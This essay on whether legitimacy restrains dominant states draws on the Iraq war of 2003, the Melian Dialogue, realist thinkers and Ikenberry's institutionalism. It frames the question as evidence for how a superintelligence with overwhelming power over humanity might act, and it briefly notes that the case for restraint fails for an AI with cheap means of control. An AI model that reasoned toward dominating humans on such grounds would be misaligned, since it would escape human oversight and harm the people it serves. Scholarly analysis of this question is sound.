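# Does legitimacy constrain militarily dominant states, and would it constrain a vastly stronger AI?

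## What would it mean for legitimacy to constrain a dominant state?

In the study of international relations, legitimacy is the belief that an actor, rule or act is rightful and that one ought to accept it, for reasons other than fear or gain. Scholars disagree about whether such beliefs limit what the most powerful states do. This question also matters for artificial intelligence. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task, might one day have a greater advantage over humanity than any state has had over its neighbours. The conduct of very strong states is some of the little evidence we have about what it would do with that advantage.

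In early March 2003 the United States had more than 200,000 troops near Iraq, and President George W. Bush said he knew they would prevail. His government still asked the United Nations Security Council, the fifteen-member body that can authorise the use of force, to vote on a new resolution against Iraq. At a news conference on 6 March, Bush promised to call that vote however many members supported the resolution (*The President's News Conference*, 2003, Public Papers of the Presidents). Asked a moment later whether the United States would look defiant if it attacked without the Council's authorisation, he answered that on matters of security "we really don't need anybody's permission."

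On 17 March the sponsors, the United States, Britain and Spain, gave up on the vote and reserved the right to take their own steps to disarm Iraq (UN News 2003). Britain's ambassador blamed the French, who had said they would veto. The French ambassador said that most of the Council would have voted against (RFE/RL 2003). The invasion began three days later. The United States had sought the Council's permission, though it said it did not need it.

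### Legitimacy, dominance and hegemony

A dominant state is one whose military power no rival or likely coalition can match. When it is also the only great power, scholars call it a unipole, usually with the United States after the collapse of the Soviet Union in mind. Hegemony is leadership that other states accept to some degree, as distinct from rule by force alone. According to Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth's *World Out of Balance* (2008), a hegemon that other states regard as legitimate meets little opposition and often gets help, while one they regard as illegitimate has to buy or force their support and use far more resources to carry out the same policies.

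People can accept an act as legitimate without liking it. Brooks and Wohlforth give the example of someone who hates war but still thinks it was the most acceptable response to what Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian leader, did in Kosovo. People may also accept an illegal act as the proper thing to do, so legitimacy differs from legality. Thomas (2013), writing about how international lawyers use the word, separates legal legitimacy (whether an act conforms to law), moral legitimacy (whether it is morally justified) and social legitimacy (whether people believe it is rightful). The dispute about dominant states concerns social legitimacy, because a belief can change how other states behave even when it is mistaken.

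Thomas also asks what any such belief is about, who holds it and on what basis. In 2003 the belief was about an invasion. The American government tried to win over Council members, allies and voters, and the basis it offered was a procedure, a Council vote. Nobody sought the approval of the people of Iraq. The audience, meaning those whose approval an actor needs or wants, need not include the people subjected to the act. Legitimation, the work of justifying an act to others so that they accept it as rightful, can succeed completely with the audience and do nothing for anyone else.

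Three schools of thought explain the purpose of this work differently. Realists hold that power and security explain what states do, and that rules reflect the distribution of power. On their view, strong states tend to win approval and can manage without it when they don't. Liberal institutionalists hold that states gain from rules and institutions because these make cooperation easier and more reliable. A strong state can therefore gain by binding itself to them, and it risks those gains when it breaks the rules. Constructivists hold that shared ideas and norms shape both what states want and what their power can achieve. Martha Finnemore (2008), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, makes a constructivist argument that a unipole must legitimate its power to use it well, and that this legitimacy depends on others.

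### Three reasons for obeying a rule

The schools disagree about motives, which Ian Hurd (1999) distinguishes in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*. An actor may obey a rule because it fears punishment, because obeying serves its own interest, or because it believes the rule is right. Hurd calls these mechanisms coercion, self-interest and legitimacy. International relations scholars had written at length about coercion (the neorealists) and self-interest (the neoliberals, who are closely related to the institutionalists), but had mostly neglected legitimacy. Hurd applies all three to the rule that states respect each other's borders.

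Fear explains some borders, such as the one between Iran and Iraq, which shifted with the two countries' balance of forces during the 1970s and 1980s. Hurd treats even their 1975 treaty as a product of that balance. Where people obey only out of fear, he expects rulers to spend heavily on enforcement and surveillance, and their subjects to disobey when nobody is looking.

A state acting from self-interest leaves its neighbour alone because it expects to gain more by not invading. There may be little to pillage in an economy built on services, or the state may want a reputation for keeping rules, which will help it in later negotiations. Hurd therefore expects such a government to recalculate constantly and be ready to drop the rule once invading becomes the better option.

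The border between the United States and Canada suggests that belief in a rule can constrain a dominant state. Canada could not defend the border with even the most ambitious military programme, so fear of Canadian arms cannot be what keeps American troops out. Hurd says nearly all governments, including strong ones, take the rule of respecting borders for granted rather than working out whether following it still benefits them. He explains this by internalisation, in which an actor comes to follow a norm because it thinks the norm is right, without weighing the rewards each time.

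The Canadian border is the most relevant case for dominant states, because there the stronger party is the one holding back. But conquering a close trading partner would be very expensive, and officials may never discuss it simply because it is so clearly against their country's interests. Hurd replies that one can always construct a self-interested explanation after the fact, and that an explanation nobody could disprove is no better a starting assumption than belief in the border's legitimacy. That is fair, but it does not show that officials hold this belief, and Hurd concedes that none of his own methods for detecting legitimacy is really falsifiable.

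More documents alone would not remove the difficulty, because all three motives produce compliance. The motives also mix, and one can turn into another. For example, many governments that began by conquest are now accepted by their citizens. Hurd rules out testing for legitimacy by looking for cases in which a state kept a rule against its own interests. A state that has internalised a rule has already changed its idea of its interests, so it feels no conflict that an observer could find.

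Beliefs about rightness can constrain a dominant state in two ways. Its own leaders may think a rule is right. Or they may not care about the rule, but other governments do, and withhold troops, bases or votes when the dominant state breaks it. In the second case the dominant state obeys out of self-interest, in Hurd's terms, though it has that interest only because others believe the rule is right. This second constraint can work even on a government without scruples, but not on one that needs nothing from anyone, which could be constrained only by its own leaders' beliefs.

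### Stopping, raising the price, decorating

People who say that legitimacy constrains a dominant state may mean that it stops the state from acting, or only that it gives the state more to lose by acting. Sceptics usually mean that it does neither, and that the state does what it would have done anyway and finds respectable reasons for it. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another.

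Concern for legitimacy did not stop the invasion of Iraq, but it might still stop a dominant state from doing other things. A government might go ahead with the war it cares about most but abandon lesser projects as soon as others disapprove, and a historian who studied only wars would miss this.

If legitimacy works by making illegitimate acts more damaging to the state that commits them, we learn little from the fact that the war took place and have to look at what the state lost by fighting it. The prospect of large enough losses will stop some acts, so the two claims overlap. The difference matters as a state grows stronger, because losses that would deter a middling power may be negligible to a unipole, whereas a leader's conviction that an act is wrong does not weaken merely because the state has more money.

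If legitimacy is only decoration, it is hard to explain why states bother with it. Stephen Krasner had argued that the great powers used the system of sovereign states to solidify their own domination. Hurd asks why, in that case, they needed to legitimate the system and what they stood to gain. Somebody's approval must have been worth having. A realist can answer that justifying oneself takes little effort, so even a small gain would explain it, and that the audience may be at home. On 6 March, a reporter put it to Bush that as many as half of Americans felt they had not seen the evidence against Iraq. The American ambassador to the UN, John Negroponte, gave another reason for wanting the second resolution. In the US government report *U.S., U.K., Spain Will Not Call for U.N. Security Council Vote*, he says that a united Council would have shown its resolve to disarm Iraq. That would make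 the vote a way to put pressure on Baghdad, whether or not anyone in Washington thought the US was obliged to get the Council's consent.

When disapproval does hurt a dominant state, how far the harm spreads matters. Brooks and Wohlforth, drawing on constructivist writers, distinguish specific from general legitimacy costs. A specific cost affects the act that others judge wrongful: they oppose it, withdraw their help, or help only if the state bribes or coerces them. A general cost weakens the state's whole position. Governments that used to go along out of habit begin to ask what they will get in return on every issue, and in extreme cases they leave the dominant state's institutions or build rival ones.

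Constructivists agree that any notable breach of the rules will bring specific costs, but it is much less clear, even among them, how many of these add up to a general cost. They often stress that settled institutions are hard to change, which suggests that an order could absorb many breaches by its leader before it weakened. Most still warn that a series of conspicuous breaches endangers the whole order. Brooks and Wohlforth think the constraint is real but overstated. In an earlier article, *International Relations Theory and the Case against Unilateralism*, they reported that the overwhelming majority of scholars in the field expected high costs if the United States made a habit of acting alone, and disputed the arguments behind that expectation.

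### The problem of evidence

A state that holds back because others would condemn it looks the same from outside as a state that never wanted to act. This is one reason the subject has more theory than data. Goodhart (2021) observes that scholars often accept in theory that legitimacy matters, then neglect it in empirical work because it is hard to measure.

Hurd considers five kinds of evidence for legitimacy's influence: how often states comply with a rule, the reasons they give for complying, the excuses they give when they do not, whether others defend a threatened institution, and whether the existing order could survive if nobody believed in it. Excuses are perhaps the most interesting, because a state that breaks a rule while claiming to follow it seems to concede that the rule has some hold on it. Negroponte did something similar when he justified action by saying that Iraq was in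 "further material breach" of a resolution the Council had passed unanimously. But a state that was only paying lip service to the rule would make the same excuse.

Hard-headed statements are no more reliable than pious ones. Hurd warns that leaders shade their accounts in both directions, to look like good citizens or to look tough. President Donald Trump's interview with the New York Times on 7 January 2026 is an example. The transcript, republished by Senate Democrats as *President Trump Speaks with Reporters from the New York Times* (2026), opens with a question about his decision to capture Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. Asked whether anything checked his ambitions abroad, Trump named his own morality and his own mind. Axios' *New year's blitz reveals Trump's limitless view of power* (2026) sets this remark beside his aide Stephen Miller's description of a world "governed by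 strength". Yet the newspaper's report, which the Deccan Herald ran as *'I don't need international law'*, also quotes him answering "I do" when pressed on whether his administration must abide by international law, though he made clear that he would decide when it applied. Taken literally, Trump was denying that other people's beliefs restrained him and claiming that his own did, but there is no particular reason to accept either claim at face value.

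What governments do is better evidence, though each claim needs a different kind. Showing that legitimacy stops a dominant state requires cases where a government wanted to act, had the means, and gave up because it expected others to think the act wrong. Cabinet papers and memoirs sometimes contain such cases. These records will understate the effect if internalisation is common, because a government that has internalised a norm may never consider breaking it.

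If a lack of legitimacy makes it harder for a dominant state to act, we should see the state change its plans or accept extra burdens. A government might delay an operation, shrink it, or recruit partners whose soldiers it does not need. It might pay more for bases or go without them. These count as evidence only if other states would have helped had they thought the act rightful. After the quarrel over Iraq, the United States struggled to win Chinese and Russian support for substantial sanctions on Iran, but Brooks and Wohlforth think a loss of legitimacy was probably not the cause, because both countries had strong commercial ties with Iran and good reason to resist anyway.

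If legitimacy is only decoration, a dominant state that acts without it should suffer no consequences, and Brooks and Wohlforth describe a case that fits this prediction. On 31 May 2003, little more than two months after the invasion of Iraq began, Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which states cooperate to stop and board ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. Its chief advocate in Washington was John Bolton, an outspoken opponent of letting international institutions constrain the United States. France and Germany, which had both opposed the war, joined as founding members, and more than 60 countries came to support it.

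The two authors bring up the initiative against a narrower idea, that a state carries a single reputation for keeping rules from one issue to the next. The initiative is evidence that the Iraq war brought no large, general penalty, at least not quickly. It is much weaker evidence that legitimacy has no real effect. The French and German governments may have thought it right to intercept such ships and wrong to invade Iraq, and a government that judges each act separately can refuse to help with a war and still join the next project. To find out whether lacking their approval made the war itself harder for the United States, one would have to look at what support they and others withheld from it.

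## Why do realists hold that legitimacy follows power?

Realists often start from a negotiation on the Greek island of Melos in 416 BC. Athens and Sparta had been enemies in the Peloponnesian War for fifteen years, and Athens ruled nearly all the islands of the Aegean and collected tribute from them. Melos, a Spartan colony, had refused to submit. It stayed neutral until Athenian troops plundered its land, and then became openly hostile. In the summer of 416 Athens sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers. Its generals sent envoys to negotiate before doing any damage.

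The account comes from *History of the Peloponnesian War* by Thucydides, a former Athenian general who was in exile at the time and did not witness the exchange. He wrote it as a dialogue, so it is better evidence of how a well-informed Athenian thought about power than of what anyone said on the island.

### The argument on Melos

The Melian leaders would not let the Athenian envoys address the citizens and met them in private. In Richard Crawley's translation, hosted online by Fordham University, the envoys begin by saying they will not claim that Athens earned its empire by defeating the Persians, or that Melos has wronged it, and they do not want to hear that Melos is innocent. They say that right is in question only between equals in power, while "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer ..." Melos can keep its land if it becomes an ally and pays tribute, but Athens will destroy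 it if it refuses.

Since the Athenian envoys will not discuss justice, the Melians argue that justice is useful to Athens. They say everyone benefits if people in danger can appeal to what is fair, and that Athens will need this protection if its empire falls, because its enemies will want revenge. This might persuade a state that expected to be weak one day. The envoys reply that the end of their empire does not frighten them, that their own subjects would be more dangerous to them than Sparta, and that they will take the risk.

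The Melians then offer to be friends of Athens and allies of neither side. The envoys answer that Melian friendship would hurt them more than Melian hostility, because sparing a small island would look like weakness. They say their subjects think that any state still independent must be strong, and that Athens leaves it alone out of fear. The Melians object that the attack will frighten other neutral states into joining Athens' enemies. The envoys reply that mainland states feel free and will be slow to take precautions, and that they worry more about islanders and resentful subjects.

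The Melians can then only put their hope in luck, the gods and Sparta. The Athenian envoys reply that hope is for people who could survive losing, and that gods and men alike rule wherever they can. They add that the Spartans are notorious for "considering what is agreeable honourable, and what is expedient just." The Melians answer that Sparta will come out of self-interest, because it would lose its friends' trust by abandoning a colony. The envoys doubt that Sparta will send an army across a sea that Athens controls.

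They were right. Melos refused the terms, the Athenians besieged it, and Thucydides mentions no Spartan attempt at rescue. The Melians twice captured part of the siege lines. That winter, after reinforcements arrived from Athens and someone inside the city betrayed it, the Melians surrendered. The Athenians killed all the grown men they captured, sold the women and children as slaves, and sent 500 colonists to live there.

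The envoys cared a great deal about whether their subjects believed Athens was strong. They said that on questions of right, the subjects thought one side had as good a case as the other.

### Was Thucydides warning Athens?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* argues against reading the Melian Dialogue as Thucydides' own view of the world, because the speeches belong to a longer story in which Athens loses. Melos was no real threat to Athens, and destroying it did not change the course of the war. On this reading, Thucydides shows that power without moderation leads to a desire for more power, and that the Athenians' hard-headed reasoning was short-sighted.

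The order of events supports this. Right after describing the killings at Melos, Thucydides reports that the Athenians decided that same winter to conquer Sicily, though most of them did not know its size or population. The expedition ended in what he calls "total destruction". The Sicilians and their allies took at least 7,000 prisoners, and few of those who sailed came home.

Then the neutral states did roughly what the Melians had said they would do. According to Thucydides, they felt that they should march against Athens without waiting to be asked, since it would probably have attacked them next if it had won in Sicily. Athens' subjects were eager to revolt. By 405 BC a Spartan army was closing in on the city, and its citizens needed the protection their envoys had dismissed as useless to Athens. The historian Xenophon wrote that they were afraid of suffering what they had done to the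 Melians.

Athens was more or less spared when it lost the war. Xenophon reports that Sparta's allies Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy the city, but the Spartans refused to enslave a people who had served Greece so well in its greatest danger, the Persian invasions. The Athenian envoys at Melos had declined to bring up that service because they thought nobody would believe it counted for anything. The Spartans may have meant what they said, but a realist would point out that destroying Athens would also have made Thebes more powerful, which Sparta had reason to avoid.

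The story is not very good evidence, though, that wrongdoing weakens the strong. The neutrals turned against Athens about three years after Melos, when it had lost its fleet. Thucydides says that they feared for their own safety, expected a short war and thought it would be creditable to take part, but not that they were angry about Melos. If the Sicilian expedition had succeeded, the massacre might have done Athens no harm. The warning reading does establish that Athens overreached, and many realists would agree with that.

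### The argument in steps

Modern realists have turned the envoys' position into a theory. No single author states it in quite this form, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. No authority stands above states, so each has to look after its own safety, and a rule holds only if someone with enough power has an interest in upholding it.
2. Powerful states therefore largely decide which rules there are, and they come to think that the rules which suit them are right for everyone.
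3. Weaker states go along because they respect the strong state's power, whatever reasons either side gives.
4. When the strong state's interests or its relative power change, the rules change too, and beliefs about what is legitimate follow.

The claim about what the powerful come to believe comes from E. H. Carr, a British historian who published *The Twenty Years' Crisis* in 1939 as an attack on idealists who hoped that law and the League of Nations would keep the peace. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his central idea was that a party's interests always determine what it regards as moral principles. He wrote that morality is the product of power. In his main example, states that have done well out of the existing order call it just and preach peace, which protects their position, while states that have done badly call it unjust and prepare for war. Carr suggested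 that if Germany became supreme in Europe, it would start talking about international solidarity as the Western powers did.

Carr thought that the powerful generally believed what they said, because people readily assume that what is best for them is best for everyone. If a historian found private letters showing that a dominant state's leaders sincerely believed in the rules they kept, Hurd could take this as a sign of internalisation. Carr would expect to find such letters anyway, and would ask whether the leaders still believed in the rules after the rules became inconvenient.

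Robert Gilpin (1983), in *War and Change in World Politics*, argues that weaker states go along with stronger ones because of prestige, meaning a state's reputation for power, especially military power. States settle most disagreements by bargaining, with an eye to what would happen if they fought, so a state with prestige can usually get its way without using force. The envoys at Melos were protecting this kind of reputation for Athens. Gilpin adds that a leading state gains some prestige, and bolsters its legitimacy, by sharing an ideology with other states and by providing public goods, such as security or open trade, that they can enjoy as well. But prestige ultimately rests on economic and military strength. Power grows at different rates in different states, and the existing system weakens when the leading state falls behind.

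John Mearsheimer applied the argument to institutions in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994). He held that institutions reflect the distribution of power, that great powers set them up out of self-interest, and that they have no independent effect on what states do. He argued that the balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union, rather than NATO, kept the peace in Cold War Europe. He saw NATO, the Western military alliance, as the form that the American side of that balance took. His claim is stronger than Gilpin's because he gives rules and approval no weight of their own.

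Stephen Krasner's *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999) finds that rulers have, throughout its history, broken a rule that nearly everyone endorses, that outsiders should not interfere in how a state governs itself. At the Congress of Berlin in 1878, for example, the great powers would recognise Romania, Serbia and Montenegro as independent only if those states gave equal rights to religious minorities, a condition the great powers did not accept for themselves. Krasner distinguishes a logic of consequences, where rulers ask what they will gain, from a logic of appropriateness, where they ask what someone in their position ought to do. He argues that rulers usually follow the logic of consequences in international politics, because no authority can settle which of several conflicting norms applies and because some states are much stronger than others. The hypocrisy is "organised" in that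 rulers keep endorsing the rule while breaking it when they have the power and a reason.

Krasner and Hurd are mostly describing different behaviour, so Krasner's cases need not contradict Hurd's view that nearly all governments take respect for borders for granted. A state can leave its neighbour's border in place and still dictate how the neighbour treats its minorities or runs its budget. Strong states may have internalised a norm against seizing territory but hardly any norm against interfering. Or they may have found that interference gets them most of what conquest would, more easily. Krasner's cases don't show which explanation is right.

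### What the argument predicts

If legitimacy follows power, a dominant state should keep rules when it gives up little by doing so. The Canadian border is a poor test because the United States would lose more than it gained by violating it. A better test is a case where a dominant state could easily have broken a rule and benefited, but kept it anyway.

If legitimacy follows power, a dominant state should also be able to reinterpret a rule it finds inconvenient, exempt itself from it or replace it, and other states should come to treat the new version as normal. If they go on treating it as a violation for decades, that would count against the theory, at least if doing so harms their interests.

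Finally, if realists are right, other states should stop penalizing a strong state once they have an interest in working with it. France and Germany's decision to join the Proliferation Security Initiative so soon after the quarrel over Iraq is what realists would expect. Realists would find it harder to explain a government that kept refusing help after it had good selfish reasons to give it.

These predictions are useful only if realists accept that evidence could refute them. After the Second World War, Hans Morgenthau made standard a version of realism in which all states pursue interest defined as power. The French sociologist Raymond Aron, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asked whether Napoleon, Stalin, Hitler and Louis XVI had therefore pursued the same foreign policy. If so, he said, the claim is incontestable but "not very instructive". Hurd's criticism of people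 who explained the Canadian border after the fact also applies to a realist who finds a hidden interest behind every act of restraint.

Carr's theory implied that dissatisfied powers would accept the international order if they received enough concessions, and he wrote about Nazi Germany as if it were a country like any other. Hitler's government took the concessions, annexed Czechoslovakia and invaded Poland. Carr may have applied the theory badly, but a theory that derives a state's aims from its position in the world will be least reliable when those aims are unusual. We cannot infer what an actor wants from its strength.

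### Balancing as a reason for restraint

Realists also disagree about how much power a state should seek. Offensive realists, most famously Mearsheimer, think that no state can be sure of others' intentions, so the safest course is to be the strongest, and great powers will expand when they expect it to work. Defensive realists, who build on Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), think that expansion usually backfires because it provokes balancing, in which other states act to offset a dominant one. They can do this with arms and alliances (hard balancing) or by using diplomacy or refusing to help (soft balancing).

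European history has many examples of states joining forces to defend themselves. Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2024), an explainer from an American think tank that favours a smaller military role abroad, lists the Habsburgs, France under the Bourbons and Napoleon, and Germany under the Kaiser and Hitler. Each tried to dominate Europe and eventually lost to a coalition. Coalition members did not need to agree about what was legitimate, and often had little in common except the wish to survive. Catholics fought beside Protestants, and capitalist states beside the communist Soviet Union.

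A strong state that understands this has a reason to hold back that is unrelated to legitimacy. In early 2003, Mearsheimer and fellow realist Stephen Walt opposed the invasion of Iraq, arguing that the United States could deter Saddam Hussein without a war.

Athens had once shown mercy for similar reasons. In 427 BC it put down a revolt in Mytilene, a city on the island of Lesbos, and the assembly voted to kill all the men and enslave the women and children. The next day it met again to reconsider. In Thucydides' version, a speaker called Diodotus argued that the Athenians should do what was useful to Athens, whatever the Mytileneans deserved. He said that rebels who expected to die anyway would hold out to the end, leaving Athens to pay for a long siege and win a ruined city that could pay no tribute. His argument won narrowly, and a ship carrying the new decision arrived just in time to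 stop the massacre, though Athens still executed those it thought most responsible. But Thucydides also says that the Athenians reopened the question because they had begun to feel that the decree was cruel, so self-interest may not fully explain their mercy.

Prudence protects the weak only while the strong have something to fear or gain from them. Diodotus wanted Mytileneans left alive to pay tribute. At Melos, Athens replaced the inhabitants with its own colonists, which left no one there to rebel. Colonial conquerors later faced similar choices, and the peoples whose labour or trade they didn't need were in more danger.

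Fear of balancing also fades as a state becomes more dominant. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that the United States had become too powerful for others to realistically balance against it. Other realists are less sure. Defense Priorities counts China and Russia as great powers and says that the American pursuit of primacy is uniting its adversaries. It also points out that a state can exhaust itself without meeting an equal. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States all failed to subdue Afghanistan, one of the poorest countries in the world, because Afghans were willing to suffer more than the invaders were. Athens's failed invasion of Sicily did it more damage than any Greek coalition had until then.

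Walt's version of balancing brings realism closer to its critics. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) he argued that states balance against threats, and that a state is more threatening if it is powerful or nearby, has offensive weapons, or seems to have aggressive intentions. When a dominant state breaks rules, others learn something about its intentions. On this view, a government might keep the rules to reassure others, even if it doesn't believe in them. The neutrals who turned on Athens had made this kind of inference about what it would do to them next, but they acted on it only when Athens was weak.

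### Why the strong explain themselves

If approval follows power anyway, it is odd that powerful states work so hard to get it. Realists can answer that public justifications commit a state to little or are meant for voters at home, but they also have more interesting answers.

In Thucydides, the Athenians justify their empire to Sparta but not to Melos. Shortly before the Peloponnesian War, Athenian envoys defended the empire at length in Sparta, which could fight Athens on roughly equal terms. They recalled what Athens had done against the Persians and claimed to be more just than their power required. At Melos, a much weaker state, the Athenians refused to make that speech. A realist would predict this difference if states justify themselves to those who can hurt or help them. The contrast is limited evidence, because Thucydides composed both speeches, but it suggests a test. Realists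 would struggle to explain dominant states taking equal trouble to justify themselves to people who could neither hurt nor help them.

The political theorist Alison McQueen argues that Thucydides, Carr and Morgenthau were all alert to rationalisation, the habit of finding good reasons for what one was going to do anyway. On this account, a government makes speeches partly for its own benefit, so the effort it puts into them is weak evidence that anyone else's approval matters. McQueen adds that realist arguments can be rationalisations too. The Athenian envoys at Melos, for example, rule out any talk of right, but still excuse themselves to the people they are about to destroy by saying that it is a law of nature for the strong to rule, that Athens did not invent it, and that anyone with the same power would do the same.

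Carr's answer is harder to fit within realism. He counted power over opinion as a form of power, along with military and economic power. A strong state that persuades people its rule is just needs fewer resources to make them comply, so strong states are right to put effort into justifying their rule. But then people who refuse to be persuaded can make ruling harder, as other theories of legitimacy say they can. Realists have to add that a strong state can usually produce the approval it needs, through propaganda, aid, schooling or simply staying in charge until people get used to it. Much of their disagreement with constructivists is about whether this is true.

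Carr wrote that those who profit most from an international order can keep it in the long run only by making enough concessions that those who profit least find it tolerable. He also admitted that "pure realism" offers nothing but a struggle for power that makes international society impossible. Even the Athenian envoys at Melos said they would rather rule the island without trouble, and they offered terms in the hope of doing so. The Melians refused, and Athens had to pay for a siege that lasted into the winter.

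## Why would a dominant state bind itself to rules?

Athens could have avoided the siege of Melos by accepting the Melians' offer of neutrality. Its envoys refused because they thought sparing the island would look weak. Liberal institutionalists think this reasoning is often a mistake, and that a strong state can gain more by accepting limits on its power than by showing that it has none. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) makes the best-known case for this view. He looks at the years just after major wars, when the fighting has destroyed the old rules and the winner has unusual influence over the new ones.

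### The bargain after a war

According to Ikenberry, the winner has three options. It can dominate the other states, using its strength to win every dispute over who gains what. It can withdraw and leave them to their quarrels. Or it can try to turn its advantage into an order that they will willingly support.

Ikenberry argues that the winner of a war should build an order because its advantage will not last. Other countries recover, and the winner begins the peace "sitting on a declining power base". In twenty years it may be unable to take what it can take by force now. Institutions can outlast its power, so the winner should use its strength at its peak to get other states into institutions that suit it and that they will find hard to leave once it has weakened. Ikenberry calls this locking in a favourable order.

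Weaker states have reasons to avoid an agreement with the much stronger winner of a war. Close ties would expose them to its power, and if they expect it to decline, they could wait for a better deal. But they also fear that without an agreement it will dominate them or abandon them to another enemy. The winner can offer to limit both dangers by using its power only within agreed rules and promising to stay. In return, the weaker states accept its leadership. Strategic restraint is the winner's choice to limit its use of power now in exchange for lasting cooperation.

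Ikenberry adds that a larger gap in power makes the bargain more likely, because the winner has more to offer and the others have more to fear. This is the least convincing step in his argument. Athens was far stronger than Melos, and the Melians risked destruction, yet Athens offered them nothing better than paying tribute. A very strong state has more to offer weaker states, but it may also want less from them.

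Ikenberry compares a successful order to a constitution. A party that wins an election gets to govern, but it can't use its victory to make itself unbeatable, so the losers can safely accept the result. Roland's review of *After Victory* (2003) quotes Ikenberry's description of stable orders as having "low returns to power and high returns to institutions". Other institutionalists, notably Robert Keohane in *After Hegemony* (1984), had seen institutions mainly as a way for states to get information about each other and cheat less, and thought they mattered most once a hegemon had declined. Ikenberry thinks they also matter at the start of a hegemon's dominance, as a way to make inequality tolerable.

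A dominant state doesn't have to be generous to bind itself to rules. Ikenberry says that after 1945 the United States tried to lock other states into institutions while leaving itself as free as possible.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a state dominating its neighbours gets 10 units of benefit from them each year. Making them comply takes 4 units in the first year and 1 unit more each year than the last, as resistance spreads and the state's lead shrinks. The state stops dominating them once enforcement uses up the whole benefit. If it restrains itself instead, it gets only 5 units a year, but its neighbours mostly comply willingly, so enforcement takes 1 unit every year.

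| Year | Domination, net gain | Domination, total | Restraint, net gain | Restraint, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 11 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 15 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 18 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| 6 | 1 | 21 | 4 | 24 |
| 7 | 0 | 21 | 4 | 28 |

The totals are level at 20 after year five, and restraint leads from year six.

These totals give a gain in year six the same value as a gain today, but few governments think that way. Suppose instead that a gain is worth 0.8 times as much for each year it is delayed. Restraint is then worth 4 + (4 × 0.8) + (4 × 0.64) and so on forever, or 4 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 20. Domination is worth 6 + (5 × 0.8) + (4 × 0.64) and so on until the gains stop, or about 15.2. If the yearly factor is 0.6, domination is worth more, at about 11.4 compared with 10 for restraint. The two are equal when the factor is roughly 0.69.

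A dominant state's patience helps the weak only because enforcement gets more expensive each year. If enforcement cost 4 every year, domination would bring in 6 a year against 4 for restraint, and even a very patient state would dominate. If the cost rose by 0.5 a year instead of 1, restraint would take nine years to catch up in total. The argument assumes that the weak become steadily harder to control, so it wouldn't apply to a state or an AI with cheap and lasting means of control.

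The example also shows a gap in the argument. The state would do better still if it dominated for the first two years, while that pays more, and then switched to restraint. If each year counts 0.8 as much as the one before, this plan is worth 22.8, against 20 for restraint from the start. An institutionalist has to argue that the state will get worse terms if it waits. Its bargaining position is strongest right after the war, and two years of domination would give its neighbours reason to distrust it. If their distrust cut the yearly gain from restraint from 4 to 3, switching would be worth only 19.6, and the state would do slightly better to restrain itself from the start.

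A dominant state can bind itself to rules purely out of self-interest. This can work even if nobody in that state thinks the rules are right, as long as its neighbours find the arrangement acceptable and comply without much policing.

### Why would anyone believe the promise?

Restraint earns 5 a year only if weaker states trust the dominant state to keep its promises. They have good reason not to, because a state that can take what it wants can break a promise not to, and the stronger it is, the less anyone can do about it. The Melians faced this credibility problem. Even if they had agreed to pay tribute, nobody could have stopped the Athenians from doubling it later or taking their land anyway.

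A state's promise is more credible if the state would find it hard to break, or if others would see the breach coming. Ikenberry thinks democracies have an advantage on both counts. Their politics are open, so foreign governments can follow policy debates instead of guessing what a monarch is thinking, and can lobby officials and legislators. *Summer Reading*, the Council on Foreign Relations' short account of his work, calls these chances to take part "voice opportunities". Deudney and Ikenberry's *The Nature and Sources of Liberal International Order* (1999) calls American hegemony "penetrated" because outsiders can influence the system from within.

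Alliances are the other source of credibility. Deudney and Ikenberry describe what they call co-binding, in which states that might threaten each other join the same institutions rather than arm against each other. Each can then constrain the others to some degree. A dominant state that has put its troops in allied countries and its generals in a joint command should find it harder to leave the alliance, or to act without warning, than one that has only signed a treaty.

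Democracy can also make promises less credible. A new government may drop what the last one agreed to, and foreigners can see how many voters want it to. In 1919 and 1920 the US Senate rejected the peace treaty that President Woodrow Wilson had negotiated, and with it American membership of the League of Nations. Ikenberry's answer is that institutions become harder to leave each year, as people build their plans around them. But this helps only institutions that survive long enough for people to depend on them.

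### The settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945

Ikenberry argues that leading states relied more on institutions as they learned to make believable commitments. The winners of earlier wars, in 1648 and 1713, had mostly tried to divide and balance power. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain tried to tie the great powers together through regular consultation. A proposal for a general security guarantee failed, mainly, in Ikenberry's view, because undemocratic governments couldn't bind themselves. Russia's foreign policy, for example, depended on Tsar Alexander I, who he says conducted it in a highly personal and eccentric way.

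The chances of a bargain looked better in 1919. The main Western powers were democracies, Wilson had ambitious plans for the League, and European leaders, who worried about both American domination and abandonment, sought a security commitment from him. Ikenberry thinks a bargain was within reach. He blames its failure on Wilson's stubbornly held ideas about law and institutions, the clumsy use of American power, and missed opportunities.

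In 1945 the United States was much further ahead of other states than it had been in 1919, or than Britain had been in 1815, and European governments were especially eager for commitments. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation of the United Nations, NATO, a security treaty with Japan, and the International Monetary Fund and World Bank, which the Allies had planned at Bretton Woods. Ikenberry thinks this settlement came closest to his model, though some states joined reluctantly.

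Ikenberry (1998), in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, draws much of his evidence from what happened after the Soviet Union collapsed. Realists had expected the Western alliance to weaken without a common enemy. He points out that it had not, and credits Western institutions. He also thinks these institutions help explain why Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO, because a West bound by its own rules seemed less likely to take advantage of the Soviet Union.

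Ikenberry builds his theory on only three settlements. The power gap and the spread of democracy were both at their greatest in 1945, so it is hard to tell which mattered more, and the Soviet threat would have pushed the Western states together anyway. Ikenberry admits that the Cold War makes the role of institutions hard to judge, which is why he gives so much weight to the 1990s. The failure of 1919 is also a problem for his theory, because if one president's personality could ruin a bargain that the conditions favoured, a later president might ruin an existing one.

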